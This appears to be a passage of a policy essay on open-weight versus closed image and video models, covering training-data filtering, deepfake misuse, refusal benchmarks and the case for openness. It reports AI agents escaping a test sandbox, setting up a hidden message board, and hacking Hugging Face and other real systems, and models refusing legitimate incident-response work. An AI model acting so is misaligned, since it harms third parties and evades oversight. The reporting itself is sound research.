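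404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever* describes pictures made by the model that show mangled hands and women with upside-down bodies. Justin Maier, who runs Civitai, the most popular site for sharing modified image models, blamed "safety," by which he meant protecting Stability AI from liability for what people made with its model. The reporter couldn't confirm this, and Stability AI did not reply.

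The company certainly filtered its data. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), its paper on the model, describes removing explicit images found by automatic detectors, images that a rating system scored as unattractive, and near-duplicates. Each of these filters could have removed pictures of people in unusual poses, and the company has not published a version of the model trained with any one of them left out.

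In its July *License Update*, Stability AI said that early tests had shown the new model to be better than its predecessor, SDXL, in most cases, but that users then found problems with body poses and words "too rarely seen in the training set". The company did not say why they were rare. Removing nudes would make some poses rarer, but the same gap would exist if the training set had never included many pictures of people lying down.

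The model's size may also have caused the distortions. Stability AI had released a version with about 2 billion parameters, while its paper describes models of up to 8 billion. Some users reported much better pictures of people from the larger version, which the company sold through its API. According to the paper, the data was filtered before the models were scaled up, so the larger model presumably learned from filtered data too. If so, filtering alone can't have caused the distortions. However, users compared only a few pictures informally, and the company may have treated the two versions differently without saying so.

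Some users also found that Stable Diffusion 3 drew bodies better when they put sexual terms in the negative prompt, a list of things the picture should not contain. This would be surprising if the model had learned nothing about sexual images. One possible reason is that the text encoder had learned the terms from other training data and still passed them on to the rest of the model.

In October 2024 Stability AI announced Stable Diffusion 3.5 with a picture of a woman lying on grass, the subject of the most ridiculed failures, as PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Can Generate Pictures of Women Lying Down on Grass* noted. In *Introducing Stable Diffusion 3.5*, the company concedes that its June model fell short. The largest new version had 8.1 billion parameters, and the company had changed the network to make training more stable. It had also adjusted the design and training method of the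 medium-sized version, which had 2.5 billion parameters. The announcement doesn't discuss filtering. The model card, *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large* (2024), mentions synthetic data and "filtered publicly available data" but doesn't say what the filter removed.

Stability AI therefore fixed much of the problem while still filtering some training data, but it changed so much at once that the cause remains unclear. To find it, the company would have to retrain the June model with the explicit images restored and nothing else changed.

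### An experiment on unsafe training images

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) later ran roughly this kind of experiment on a different model. In *No Safe Dose*, they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter image model seven times on datasets that differed only in size and in their share of unsafe images. They began with 7.94 million images, most or all of them generated by other AI models. A classifier flagged 96,000 of these, or 1.2%, as unsafe. Its categories include violence, weapons, hate and self-harm as well as nudity and sex. The researchers removed the flagged images from one version of the dataset and repeated them in others to raise their share to 5% or 9.6%.

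They then gave each model 10,000 prompts, nine-tenths of which they had chosen to provoke unsafe pictures. To measure quality, they had each model draw 30,000 pictures from captions of ordinary photographs. FID, one of their measures, compares the overall statistics of the generated pictures with those of real photographs, so lower is better. ImageReward predicts which pictures people would like, so higher is better. These are the results for the four versions trained on about 8 million images:

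| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe pictures (%) | FID | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (filtered) | 16.6 | 28.1 | −1.226 |
| 1.2% (original) | 20.6 | 27.9 | −1.191 |
| 5% | 25.5 | 28.0 | −1.189 |
| 9.6% | 26.4 | 27.7 | −1.214 |

Filtering made the model safer and had no clear effect on quality. The filtered version had the worst ImageReward score, but the version with the most unsafe images had the second worst, so the scores don't follow the amount of filtering. CLIPscore, which measures how well a picture matches its caption, was 0.260 or 0.261 for all four versions.

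The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. The two rise together in a dataset of fixed size, so Friedrich and colleagues separated them by putting the same 96,000 unsafe images into a set of one million, where they made up 9.6%. A model trained on this set produced unsafe pictures 26.2% of the time, almost exactly as often as the one trained on 829,000 unsafe images among 8.6 million, also about 9.6%. On harmless prompts, about 1% of each model's pictures were classified as unsafe, which the researchers attribute to classifier errors.

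Removing all the flagged images still left a rate of 16.6%. Part of the remainder came from the text encoder, which others had trained on web text. Replacing it with SafeCLIP, an encoder modified to forget unsafe associations, lowered the filtered model's rate to 9.6%. Nudity depended strongly on the training images, appearing in 4.5% of all pictures from the original version and 2.7% from the filtered one. Hate and self-harm showed no consistent relation to the share of unsafe data, perhaps because they depend more on context than on knowing what a particular thing looks like.

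The experiment is strong evidence that a developer can remove a small amount of unsafe material without lowering general quality. It is weaker evidence about Stable Diffusion 3. Friedrich and colleagues removed 1.2% of the images, while Stability AI has not said how many its filter removed. FID also averages over thousands of everyday scenes, so a model could score well and still draw people lying down badly. Since the training pictures came from other image models, the developers of those models may already have filtered out most of the explicit images that supposedly help a model learn anatomy.

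Friedrich works at Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image models and supplied some of the computing power. The company would benefit from a finding that filtering does little harm to model quality, but it also has reason to prefer that people don't measure its models' unsafe output, which the researchers did. They found that recent open-weight models produce unsafe pictures more often than those of 2022, though the rate of nudity has stayed fairly stable. They suggest that most large developers now filter sexual images but pay less attention to other harms. If they are right, image models have improved a great deal since 2022 despite the filtering.

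### What users did with the filtered Stable Diffusion 2

Stability AI's older models provide a rougher test, because the company filtered the training data for Stable Diffusion 2 much more than for Stable Diffusion 1. It trained the Stable Diffusion 1 models on LAION-5B, a collection of five billion web images that included pornography and, as researchers later discovered, images of child sexual abuse. For Stable Diffusion 2, released in November 2022, it removed adult content with LAION's filter.

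*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared the amount of sexual content on Civitai made with Stable Diffusion 1 and Stable Diffusion 2. Three searches for sexual images returned more than 179,000 results for Stable Diffusion 1 and 128 for Stable Diffusion 2. People had also published 37,075 versions of Stable Diffusion 1 fine-tuned for sexual content, and 186 of Stable Diffusion 2.

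Filtering probably explains only part of this drop, because people also made far fewer ordinary fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 2. Kamachee and colleagues give the ratio of sexual to other fine-tuned versions as 0.49 for the first generation and 0.20 for the second, which implies about 76,000 ordinary versions of the first and only about 930 of the second. Sexual versions fell by a factor of 200 and ordinary ones by a factor of 80. One user they quote called the model poor for "celebrities, artists, and NSFW content", and an adult filter isn't meant to remove celebrities or painters' styles. Other changes to the model therefore probably drove away more users than the filter did.

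SDXL, which followed in July 2023, shows how little outsiders can infer about training data from the finished model. Kamachee and colleagues found 19,015 sexual versions of it and suspect that Stability AI had resumed training on sexual images. Maier had claimed in December 2023 that the company had filtered those images out, and that SDXL drew bodies worse than its predecessors as a result. SDXL's technical report doesn't show which account is right. In any case, people who wanted sexual images could keep using Stable Diffusion 1, whose weights they already had.

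### The gap between open and closed video models

The best open-weight video model is now fairly close to the best closed one. Arena (2026), a website where visitors choose between two videos made from the same prompt, had collected nearly a million votes on 51 models by 1 December. It turns them into scores like those of chess players. The closed models near the top come from both American and Chinese companies:

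| Rank | Model | Developer | Access | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | Google | Closed | 1,541 |
| 4 | Kling 4.0 | Kling AI | Closed | 1,505 |
| 5 | Grok Imagine Video 1.5 | xAI | Closed | 1,487 |
| 7 | Seedance 2.0 | ByteDance | Closed | 1,480 |
| 8 | Wan 3.0 | Alibaba | Closed | 1,476 |
| 11 | H3 | MiniMax | Open-weight | 1,456 |
| 14 | Sora 2 Pro | OpenAI | Closed | 1,368 |
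| 15 | Veo 3.1 | Google | Closed | 1,364 |

H3 is 85 points behind the leader, Google's model. Under the usual formula, that gap means viewers would prefer Google's model about 62% of the time. Only differences between such scores can be interpreted, so Arena's statement that H3 reaches 95% of the top score means little.

H3 is further behind in time than that suggests. MiniMax published its weights on 3 August, according to Yicai's *通用视频模型MiniMax H3正式开源* (2026), while the higher-scoring Seedance 2.0 dates from March. H3 was therefore at least four months behind when its weights came out. No open-weight model had overtaken H3 on Arena by 1 December, so the lag had grown to at least eight months. That is longer than Kimi's lag on a general index of language ability, but the comparison is rough because the two rankings measure very different things.

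The gap was much wider before H3 came out. All of the top twelve models in Arena's ranking of 12 May 2026 were closed. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, from about the same time, lists Seedance 2.0 at 1,211 and the best open-weight model, LTX-2.3 Fast from Lightricks, at 976. A 235-point gap means viewers would prefer the closed model about 79% of the time. H3, a single release from one company, then closed most of the gap. The Decoder's *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model to top an AI video ranking* reported that H3 led one ranking for a time.

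The downloadable version of H3 leaves out the part that produces high-resolution video and the part that converts prompts and reference material into a structured form for the model, both of which MiniMax kept back. It makes video with at most 768 lines. Arena doesn't state which resolution it tested, so its score may overstate how well the downloadable version performs.

### Testing the ethical explanation on video

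If filtering causes the gap, open-weight video models trained on lightly filtered data should match closed ones, and those trained on heavily filtered data should trail. This is hard to check because most developers disclose almost nothing about how they chose their data.

Kamachee and colleagues read the technical reports of ten popular open-weight video models. Alibaba's report on Wan 2.1 covers sexual content in one sentence, which says that the company scored all its training data for such content and filtered out what was inappropriate. The reports on HunyuanVideo, Stable Video Diffusion and LTX-Video don't mention filtering sexual material. None of these four reports describes training the finished model to suppress sexual content, testing whether it could produce any, or releasing it in stages. The licences for HunyuanVideo and Stable Video Diffusion forbid sexual images of people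 without their consent, but nobody can enforce that term on a private copy.

The first prediction fails on this evidence. HunyuanVideo 1.5 is 41st of the 51 models on Arena and Wan 2.2 is 45th, although neither family's developer documents strict filtering. The models' age explains much of their low ranking. HunyuanVideo 1.5 is one place above Google's closed Veo 2, and both open-weight models rank above OpenAI's original Sora. The open Wan models also trail partly because Alibaba hasn't released the weights of their successor, Wan 3.0, which is 37 places above Wan 2.2.

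However, a developer may filter its data without reporting it. The developers of another model, CogVideoX, told Kamachee and colleagues by email that they had filtered out some sexual material, though their report doesn't mention this. The other nine developers didn't reply. Developers may therefore have removed a good deal of data from the training sets of some models that appear unfiltered.

The second prediction is harder to test because none of these reports describes heavy filtering. The nearest case is Lightricks, which trained its earlier LTXV-13B on licensed material. H3 scores 1,159 and Lightricks' newer LTX-2.5 Fast scores 939 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, a late 2026 ranking with a different scale from the earlier one. With that gap, viewers would prefer H3 about 78% of the time.

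The ethical explanation would predict that result if Lightricks still relied on licensed video and MiniMax did not. But both models are open-weight, so openness can't explain the difference between them, and the companies also differ in staff and computing power, among other things. Licensing is also a different restriction from removing sexual images, since a developer could license pornography or scrape only videos without sexual content.

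Closed models trained on licensed video would help separate the effects of ethically sourced data from those of openness. Adobe, for example, advertises its closed Firefly video model as trained on licensed and public-domain material. If models like that scored lower than closed ones trained on scraped video, despite similar budgets, then relying on licensed data would lower scores even when the weights stay closed. If they scored as well, something other than licensing would have to explain Lightricks' low scores.

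Closed developers also differ in how much sexual content they permit. xAI deliberately lets Grok Imagine make sexual videos, which is rare among the leading closed services. *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator* reports that the first version debuted first in Artificial Analysis' video rankings, and that xAI disclosed nothing about how it had built the model. A permissive company could thus build a leading model, but xAI has not kept its lead over closed rivals, and the model's successor is now 54 points behind Google's on Arena.

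MiniMax responded to the loss of control that comes with open release by restricting the licence, not by changing the model's training data. It offers H3 everywhere through its own service but doesn't allow people to use the downloaded weights in certain regions without a formal licence. MiniMax explains that once users can modify and distribute a model, it is much harder to ensure that they comply with copyright and safety rules. This supports the premise that publishing a model removes its developer's controls, but restricting the licence doesn't reduce the model's performance.

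### The models behind sexual deepfakes

A sexual deepfake is a realistic sexual image or video of a real person who hasn't agreed to it. Most victims are women and girls. In January 2026 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child sexual abuse material online, reported finding about 265 times as many realistic AI videos of such abuse in 2025 as in 2024. The multiple is so large because the 2024 count was very small, but the charity had clearly begun to find such videos regularly.

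Kamachee and colleagues wanted to know which open-weight models people use for this. They couldn't observe private use, so they counted public traces of sexual content in general and assumed that the models popular for that were also popular for this use. They studied the ten model families with more than 10,000 downloads on Hugging Face in the month before 8 October 2025. For each family, they counted search results in three sexual and three ordinary Reddit forums, fine-tuned versions on Civitai and a site that archives it, and videos on Civitai.

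They then divided each model's share of the sexual results by its share of the other results. A ratio above 1 means that people use the model for sexual content more than its general popularity would suggest:

| Model | Reddit posts | Fine-tuned versions | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 2.54 | 1.50 | 1.04 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 1.90 | 0.89 | No data |
| HunyuanVideo | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.48 |
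| LTX-Video | 0.04 | 2.33 | 0.17 |
| Mochi 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | No data |

Kamachee and colleagues name the first four as disproportionately used for sexual content. The evidence is good for Wan, which is above 1 on all three measures. HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video each exceed 1 on only one, and LTX-Video is near zero on Reddit. Even Wan's result is due in large part to its popularity, since it was used to make 94% of the sexual videos in the Civitai sample but also 91% of the others.

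The researchers attribute the pattern to a combination of three choices by developers, who trained on web data containing sexual material, added few lasting safeguards and published the weights. Stability AI had made the same choices with Stable Diffusion in 2022. The first version came with a filter that blocked explicit pictures, but anyone could disable it by editing the code that runs the model. Within weeks, a technique called DreamBooth let people teach the model a particular face from three to five photographs, so a few pictures from someone's social media page were enough to generate images of them. Others then built applications that did this for customers with no technical skill.

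Filtering the training data is harder to undo than a safeguard in a line of code, since someone who wants sexual videos must first fine-tune the model to make them. But a developer can report filtering and still publish a model that people readily adapt to that use, as Alibaba did with Wan. Kamachee and colleagues couldn't tell whether Alibaba's filter was weak or whether fine-tuning restored what the filter had removed, because the company published no details.

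They also reject the argument that safeguards on new models are pointless while old ones remain available. They argue that many offenders are teenagers with little skill, and that small obstacles stop people like that. Their evidence is a piracy study, which found that removing links to pirated copies from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14%. That effect is modest and comes from a different market. Stable Diffusion 2 is a closer but less encouraging precedent, because its filter didn't stop people from making sexual images with the earlier model. Safeguards should matter more when a new model, such as H3, is much better than the open-weight models people already have, such as Wan 2.2 and HunyuanVideo 1.5.

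Model-sharing sites have tried to limit the damage after release. In May 2025 Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people. Users then re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, where some stayed for nearly five months despite requests to remove them.

### Refusals by open and closed video models

Potter, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VMDT*, compared four open video models with three closed ones. They wrote 780 prompts covering 13 kinds of risk. Half the design consisted of direct requests for harmful videos, and the other half disguised the harmful intent in innocent-looking wording. GPT-4o then judged ten frames from each video, agreeing with human judges 86% of the time. A separate test measured how accurately each model followed ordinary and tricky prompts about objects, actions and numbers:

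| Model | Access | Harmful requests not refused (%) | Harmful videos produced (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoCrafter2 | Open | 100 | 24 | 35.7 |
| CogVideoX-5B | Open | 100 | 36 | 37.8 |
| OpenSora 1.2 | Open | 100 | 33 | 37.1 |
| Vchitect-2.0 | Open | 100 | 33 | 49.0 |
| Luma | Closed | 75 | 17 | 67.6 |
| Pika | Closed | 97 | 40 | 63.0 |
| Nova Reel | Closed | 37 | 10 | 45.9 |

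None of the open models refused any prompts. A video model turns whatever text it receives into frames, and refusals usually come from a separate program that checks the prompt. The open models still produced harmful videos for only a quarter to a third of the prompts. Potter and colleagues think the lower rates on disguised requests reflect a lack of ability, since the models often failed to depict what the prompt implied. That protection should shrink as open-weight video models improve.

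Closed access didn't guarantee safety either. Pika, a closed model, refused almost no requests and produced harmful videos more often than any open model. Amazon's Nova Reel was the safest, but that result calls for some caution because two of the researchers work at Amazon.

The last column is a small test of whether caution makes a video model worse. Nova Reel, the most cautious model, was the least accurate of the closed ones, which fits the idea. But Luma was the most accurate of all seven models and produced the second-fewest harmful videos. The table includes only three closed models, each from a different company, so it shows little more than that a model can be both fairly safe and accurate. All seven are also several generations older than the leaders on Arena.

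### Abuse through closed services

Kamachee and colleagues counted mentions of Grok Imagine in the same Reddit forums in November 2025. Grok accounted for 12.7% of the sexual results, but people mentioned it less often there than in the ordinary forums, with a ratio of 0.58. With Grok included, which changed the other models' shares, Wan's ratio was 1.39. At that point Grok, a closed service that allowed sexual content, was still less associated with it than Wan, the leading open-weight model.

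That changed in late December 2025, when people began using Grok's image editing on X to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent. The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh counted 7,751 sexualised images in one hour on 8 January 2026. Users needed only an existing photograph and a request on a social network they already used, with no graphics card, download or fine-tuned model.

OpenAI's DALL-E 2, a closed model released in April 2022, is a contrasting case. OpenAI removed explicit images from the training data, blocked prompts that asked for sexual content or named celebrities, checked the generated images and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers later got some explicit images past these safeguards, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no one who used the model to make sexual deepfakes of individuals at scale. OpenAI filtered the data even though it never intended to publish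 the weights, so this ethical choice doesn't depend on openness.

xAI could have blocked such requests for every user at once, which Alibaba cannot do for copies of Wan on other people's computers. It used that power only in part. NBC News, which Kamachee and colleagues cite, reported that after the backlash X limited some of the sexual deepfakes but that Grok would still make them.

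## The case that openness makes AI safer in the long run

xAI's handling of Grok bears out an old complaint of people who favour open release, that a closed model is only as safe as its owner chooses to make it. They think publishing weights is safer in the end. Outsiders can then find and fix faults, independent researchers can do safety work that an API doesn't allow, defenders get tools as strong as the attackers', and a few companies no longer hold all the power or cause all the failures. The best evidence is for the help to defenders, because an open-weight model did useful work after a real attack in July 2026. The evidence that outsiders repair faulty models is much thinner, and the favourite comparison, with open-source software, fits only part of the problem.

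### Who makes the case

In late 2023, Ben Brooks, Stability AI's head of public policy, made the argument to American senators. His *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* treated safety partly as a question of whether a product works as it should. Brooks thought openness helps with this because researchers and authorities can "look under the hood" of a model, and businesses can correct its faulty behavior before customers use it. He conceded that open models pose "unique challenges" on misuse, and mentioned disinformation, deepfakes and attacks on software.

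Brooks proposed combining several protections against misuse. Developers filter the training data, companies that host a model screen its prompts and outputs, the law punishes people who use it to do harm, and other AI tools detect the results. Brooks admitted that none of these is foolproof. Someone who runs a private copy also avoids the screening, so only the other three protections apply.

In a July 2024 essay, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that open-source AI "will be safer than the alternatives" (quoted in LWN, 2024). He also wrote that it would keep power out of the hands of a few companies and spread the technology more evenly and safely. A year later, he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it published (reported in Fortune, 2025), and Meta has since kept its strongest models closed.

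The current statement of this case is the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, in which Nvidia and 24 other organisations asked American policymakers on 24 July 2026 to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. The first signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir, Mistral, Hugging Face, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and the security company CrowdStrike. By the end of the day there were 32 signatories, including OpenAI, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). More than 270 had signed by 3 August, including Google, Amazon and SpaceX, but not Anthropic.

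The letter's signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Developers lose control of the weights once they release them, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The signatories don't discuss what people might do with those versions. They respond to the risks by pointing to the benefits of openness for defence and oversight.

Many signatories would also make money from the policy they recommend. Shepard (2026) notes in Fortune that wider use of open-weight models could increase sales of Nvidia's chips. Fireworks AI and Together AI sell access to models that other companies publish, and Hugging Face hosts them. Mozilla, Arena and Interconnects, which publish comparisons of open and closed models, signed too.

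Closed developers also have interests at stake. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, observed on the first day that the three biggest companies that hadn't signed, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, would gain most from a crackdown on open weights. Two of the three then signed, so a company's business model doesn't reliably predict its position, and it doesn't show whether the argument is right.

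### Finding faults and repairing them

People outside a company find faults in what it publishes. Users soon discovered that Stable Diffusion 3 couldn't draw a person lying down. Researchers could inspect LAION-5B, the dataset behind Stable Diffusion 1, because its makers had published it, and they found images of child sexual abuse in it.

But outsiders can find many faults without the weights, by examining what a model produces. This is how the New York Times showed that GPT-4 reproduced Times articles, and how Potter and colleagues showed that the closed video model Pika refused almost no requests. Having the weights matters more for tracing a fault to its source and repairing it.

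SafeCLIP, the text encoder that researchers modified to forget unsafe associations, is one such repair. Friedrich and colleagues made an image model noticeably safer by swapping it in. Only the developer could make that swap in a closed model. But SafeCLIP protects only people who install it, and anyone who wants violent or sexual pictures can keep the old encoder.

Brooks told the senators that ordinary developers can make repairs like this cheaply, by fine-tuning a model to reduce bias, misinformation or toxic language. That is true, but fine-tuning a model to remove a safeguard is just as cheap. Users found the fault in Stable Diffusion 3, but Stability AI made the repair that mattered, four months later, in a new model. A closed developer could have done the same after complaints from its customers. Nvidia and its fellow signatories say that a broad community will identify vulnerabilities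 and develop safeguards, but they give no example of a model that outsiders made safer.

### The comparison with open-source software

The signatories cite open-source software as a precedent. It now supports most of the internet, they point out, and it showed that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity". Security experts once worried that publishing a program's code would mainly help attackers. In practice, many people read the code, some find and fix flaws, and the maintainers send the fixes to everyone who installs updates.

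A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers, so there is no single number or line of code to fix when it helps with a cyberattack. Developers correct a model by training it further, which may change other behaviour as well, and they then have to test whether the fault is gone. Brooks acknowledged part of this difficulty in 2023, warning that models can "reason" in unfamiliar ways and that it can be hard to tell how one reached an answer.

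An open-weight model is in this respect closer to a finished program published without its source code, because users can run and alter it but can't see what went into it. A fully open model is more like open-source software, because outsiders can look for the cause of a fault in the training data, remove it and retrain the model. The letter is about open weights, and most of its signatories that publish models keep the data private. It does ask policymakers to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, which would help.

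Open-source software has done well even though old copies stay in use for years, because most users want to install fixes. An out-of-date web server is mainly a danger to its owner. The same reasoning applies to a model that gives wrong medical advice or treats job applicants unfairly, since the hospital or employer running it has good reason to switch to a better version.

The software precedent doesn't hold for a model that helps people break into networks, because the person running the model isn't its victim and regards the fault as a useful feature. So the precedent supports openness where a model's faults hurt its users, but gives little support where the users hurt someone else. Brooks drew much the same distinction between two kinds of safety in 2023.

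### Safety research that needs the weights

Researchers can answer some questions about a model only with access to its internal calculations. Brooks mentioned interpretability, the study of how those calculations produce the model's behaviour. The SafeCLIP experiment is a small example of a safety finding that required published weights. Friedrich and colleagues traced part of the unsafe output to the text encoder by replacing it. Researchers also needed the weights of Llama 3.1 to calculate how much of a Harry Potter book it could reproduce.

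Closed developers can give selected researchers access to their models. The British and American government institutes have tested closed models with the outer safeguards switched off. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated the models behind OpenAI's July incident and published their own report, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). But the developer decides who gets access, when, and how much they see. Researchers who download an open model don't need the developer's permission to study it, and they keep the model even if their findings embarrass the developer.

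Open-weight models also have a drawback for this work. They trail closed models by about six months, so researchers who rely on them may encounter a new kind of misbehaviour that much later than closed developers do. OpenAI's agents, for instance, built a secret message board and used it to divide up work. OpenAI traced this partly to earlier training that allowed agents to cooperate. It found this by reading records of the training runs and the models' written reasoning. Someone with only the weights could have studied the finished behaviour but would have had no training records showing how it developed.

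OpenAI expects many other models, "including open-source ones", will soon be as capable as the ones in the incident. If so, independent researchers will be able to study this sort of behaviour directly, but anyone else will be able to run the models too.

### What defenders did with an open-weight model

In mid-July 2026 Hugging Face found that an AI system had broken into its servers over a weekend. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder had uploaded a malicious dataset that made one of the company's machines run the intruder's code, then stolen passwords and moved on to other machines. It left a log of more than 17,000 events, which Hugging Face needed to go through to find out what the intruder had touched and which passwords to replace.

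Hugging Face first gave the log to leading closed models, which Fortune (2026) reports were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. They refused much of the work because the log was full of real attack commands, and their safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what it says would normally take days. None of the stolen passwords or attack data left the company.

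The attacker turned out to be a group of OpenAI's models. In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Sherman (2026) notes the oddity that an American model attacked an American company and a Chinese one helped defend it. Willison (2026) calls the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is making software harder to secure.

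David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, drew a similar lesson. He claimed that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on (SiliconANGLE, 2026). This is an anecdote from someone arguing for a policy, but it fits what happened at Hugging Face.

The incident shows that GLM-5.2 was good enough to read a log after the attack, but not that it could have kept the intruder out. Nvidia and the other signatories say that defenders need models with "comparable capabilities" to those of attackers, and Hugging Face didn't have one. GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models at hacking, and OpenAI describes the main attacker as a highly capable research model.

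The obstacle was a safeguard that treated everyone alike, and Anthropic could also have removed it without openness, by giving vetted security teams a version that does this work. Hugging Face itself writes that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". A local copy would still have advantages, because a company in the middle of an attack may not have time to apply for special access and may not want to send stolen passwords to another firm.

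Attackers can also download GLM-5.2. Hugging Face's experience shows a real benefit, but not how large it is compared with the harm. Hugging Face also had the staff and machines to run a very large model at short notice. One reader of its disclosure asked whether smaller organisations could do anything useful with a smaller model, and the answer matters a lot if the benefit is supposed to reach defenders in general.

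### Failures at closed developers

The signatories also argue that closed models aren't safe by default, since they can "be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". They published this three days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face.

OpenAI had been testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to turn a software flaw into a working attack. Such tests run in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards to measure what they could do. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software from an internal server that did. The agents found flaws in that server, made it send internet requests for them, and used it to leave messages for one another.

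The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents went looking for the answers online. They found 14 accidentally exposed Hugging Face credentials and used previously unknown flaws to run their own code on the company's machines. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran code on 41 production servers, took complete control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. None of this improved their scores. Many of the agents already had the answer and wrongly believed that the grader required more.

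OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. One of its teams saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July didn't realise how significant this was. They rebuilt the server, testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, after the agents had also broken into an OpenAI research cluster.

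Anthropic then searched its records and found three incidents of its own. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that a testing partner's machines had internet access by mistake, although Claude had been told they didn't. Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations in six of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed. The earliest incident was in April. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

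The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised this and carried on, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Mythos had considered that the attack might be real, then convinced itself that it wasn't. A newer research model broke into one company and stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational mistake than to a failure of the models' values, which is fair for the internet connection but less so for Opus 4.7's decision to carry on.

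Axios reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing. Meta publishes some of its models, so the problem isn't limited to companies that keep all of theirs closed.

These cases are strong evidence against trusting a developer simply because it keeps its weights private, but much weaker evidence for publishing them. The failures happened in internal tests, which a responsible open developer also has to run, and OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage. Publishing finished models wouldn't have revealed what that model was doing, but outside inspection of the tests or a duty to report incidents might have.

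Anthropic adds that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did. A downloaded model has no such outer safeguards. Because OpenAI had the only copies, it was also able to lock away the weights of the main model responsible after the incident and delay some of its training.

### Spreading power and failure

The signatories argue that relying on a handful of closed models creates "single points of failure" and leaves critical technology with a few providers. Brooks made the same point for hospitals, banks and public agencies, which can run an open model in-house without handing over confidential data. Sacks has called the leading closed labs a duopoly in revenue from AI models and accused them of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competitors.

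Hugging Face's experience supports this to a degree. When one provider's rules blocked its work, it could move to a model that no provider could shut off. Competition among hosts has the same effect on a smaller scale. Seven companies offered Meta's Muse Spark Open on the day of its release, so a customer who had a dispute with one could have moved to another without changing models.

Publishing models spreads their use much more than the ability to make them. Only a few companies can afford to train one that comes near the closed leaders, and they can stop publishing whenever they like, as Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max. Meta's change of course since Zuckerberg's essay also illustrates this risk. If keeping power dispersed depends on these companies continuing to give away their best work, they still have a great deal of power.

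Open models can have single points of failure too. Many of the models that developers have built on Alibaba's Qwen family could inherit the same weakness from the original. Although these models look varied, the discovery of a shared weakness could affect many of them at once, and nobody could correct them all.

Whether dispersed power makes AI safer depends on the risk. It is a sensible protection against a company or government that abuses its control over AI. But it can increase the risk of accidents and misuse, because thousands of anonymous users can't agree to stop something the way a few developers can. Advocates of openness tend to count only protection against abuse of power as safety, while their opponents tend to count only protection against accidents and misuse.

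### The White House exemption

Advocates won a political victory within two weeks of the letter. On 4 August 2026 the White House showed technology companies a framework under which they could voluntarily submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before release. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. It does not restrict open models after release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported the same in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, citing three people familiar with the policy.

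American open-weight models were therefore exempt, although Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported that the government might review them later if their abilities increased sharply. Chinese developers were never likely to join a scheme that relies on goodwill towards Washington. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer says the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen".

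Officials may have exempted open models because the models were less capable, or to avoid slowing American companies down, so the exemption doesn't show that officials judged them to be safer. The exemption is hard to defend as a safety measure, because testing before release matters more for a model that nobody can recall. A voluntary test is also much less restrictive than the prohibition that the signatories feared.

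On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back in* (2026) said that officials were reportedly preparing to bring powerful open-weight models into the scheme. The White House still hadn't published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders couldn't check whether open-weight models were still exempt.

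### What "in the long run" has to mean

A claim about the long run needs a date, or its supporters can dismiss any bad year as the short run. Suppose that in month t a release adds harm A(t), through people who misuse the model, and prevents harm P(t), through repairs, research and better defence. The claim is then that for some stated number of months T:

P(1) + P(2) + … + P(T) > A(1) + A(2) + … + A(T)

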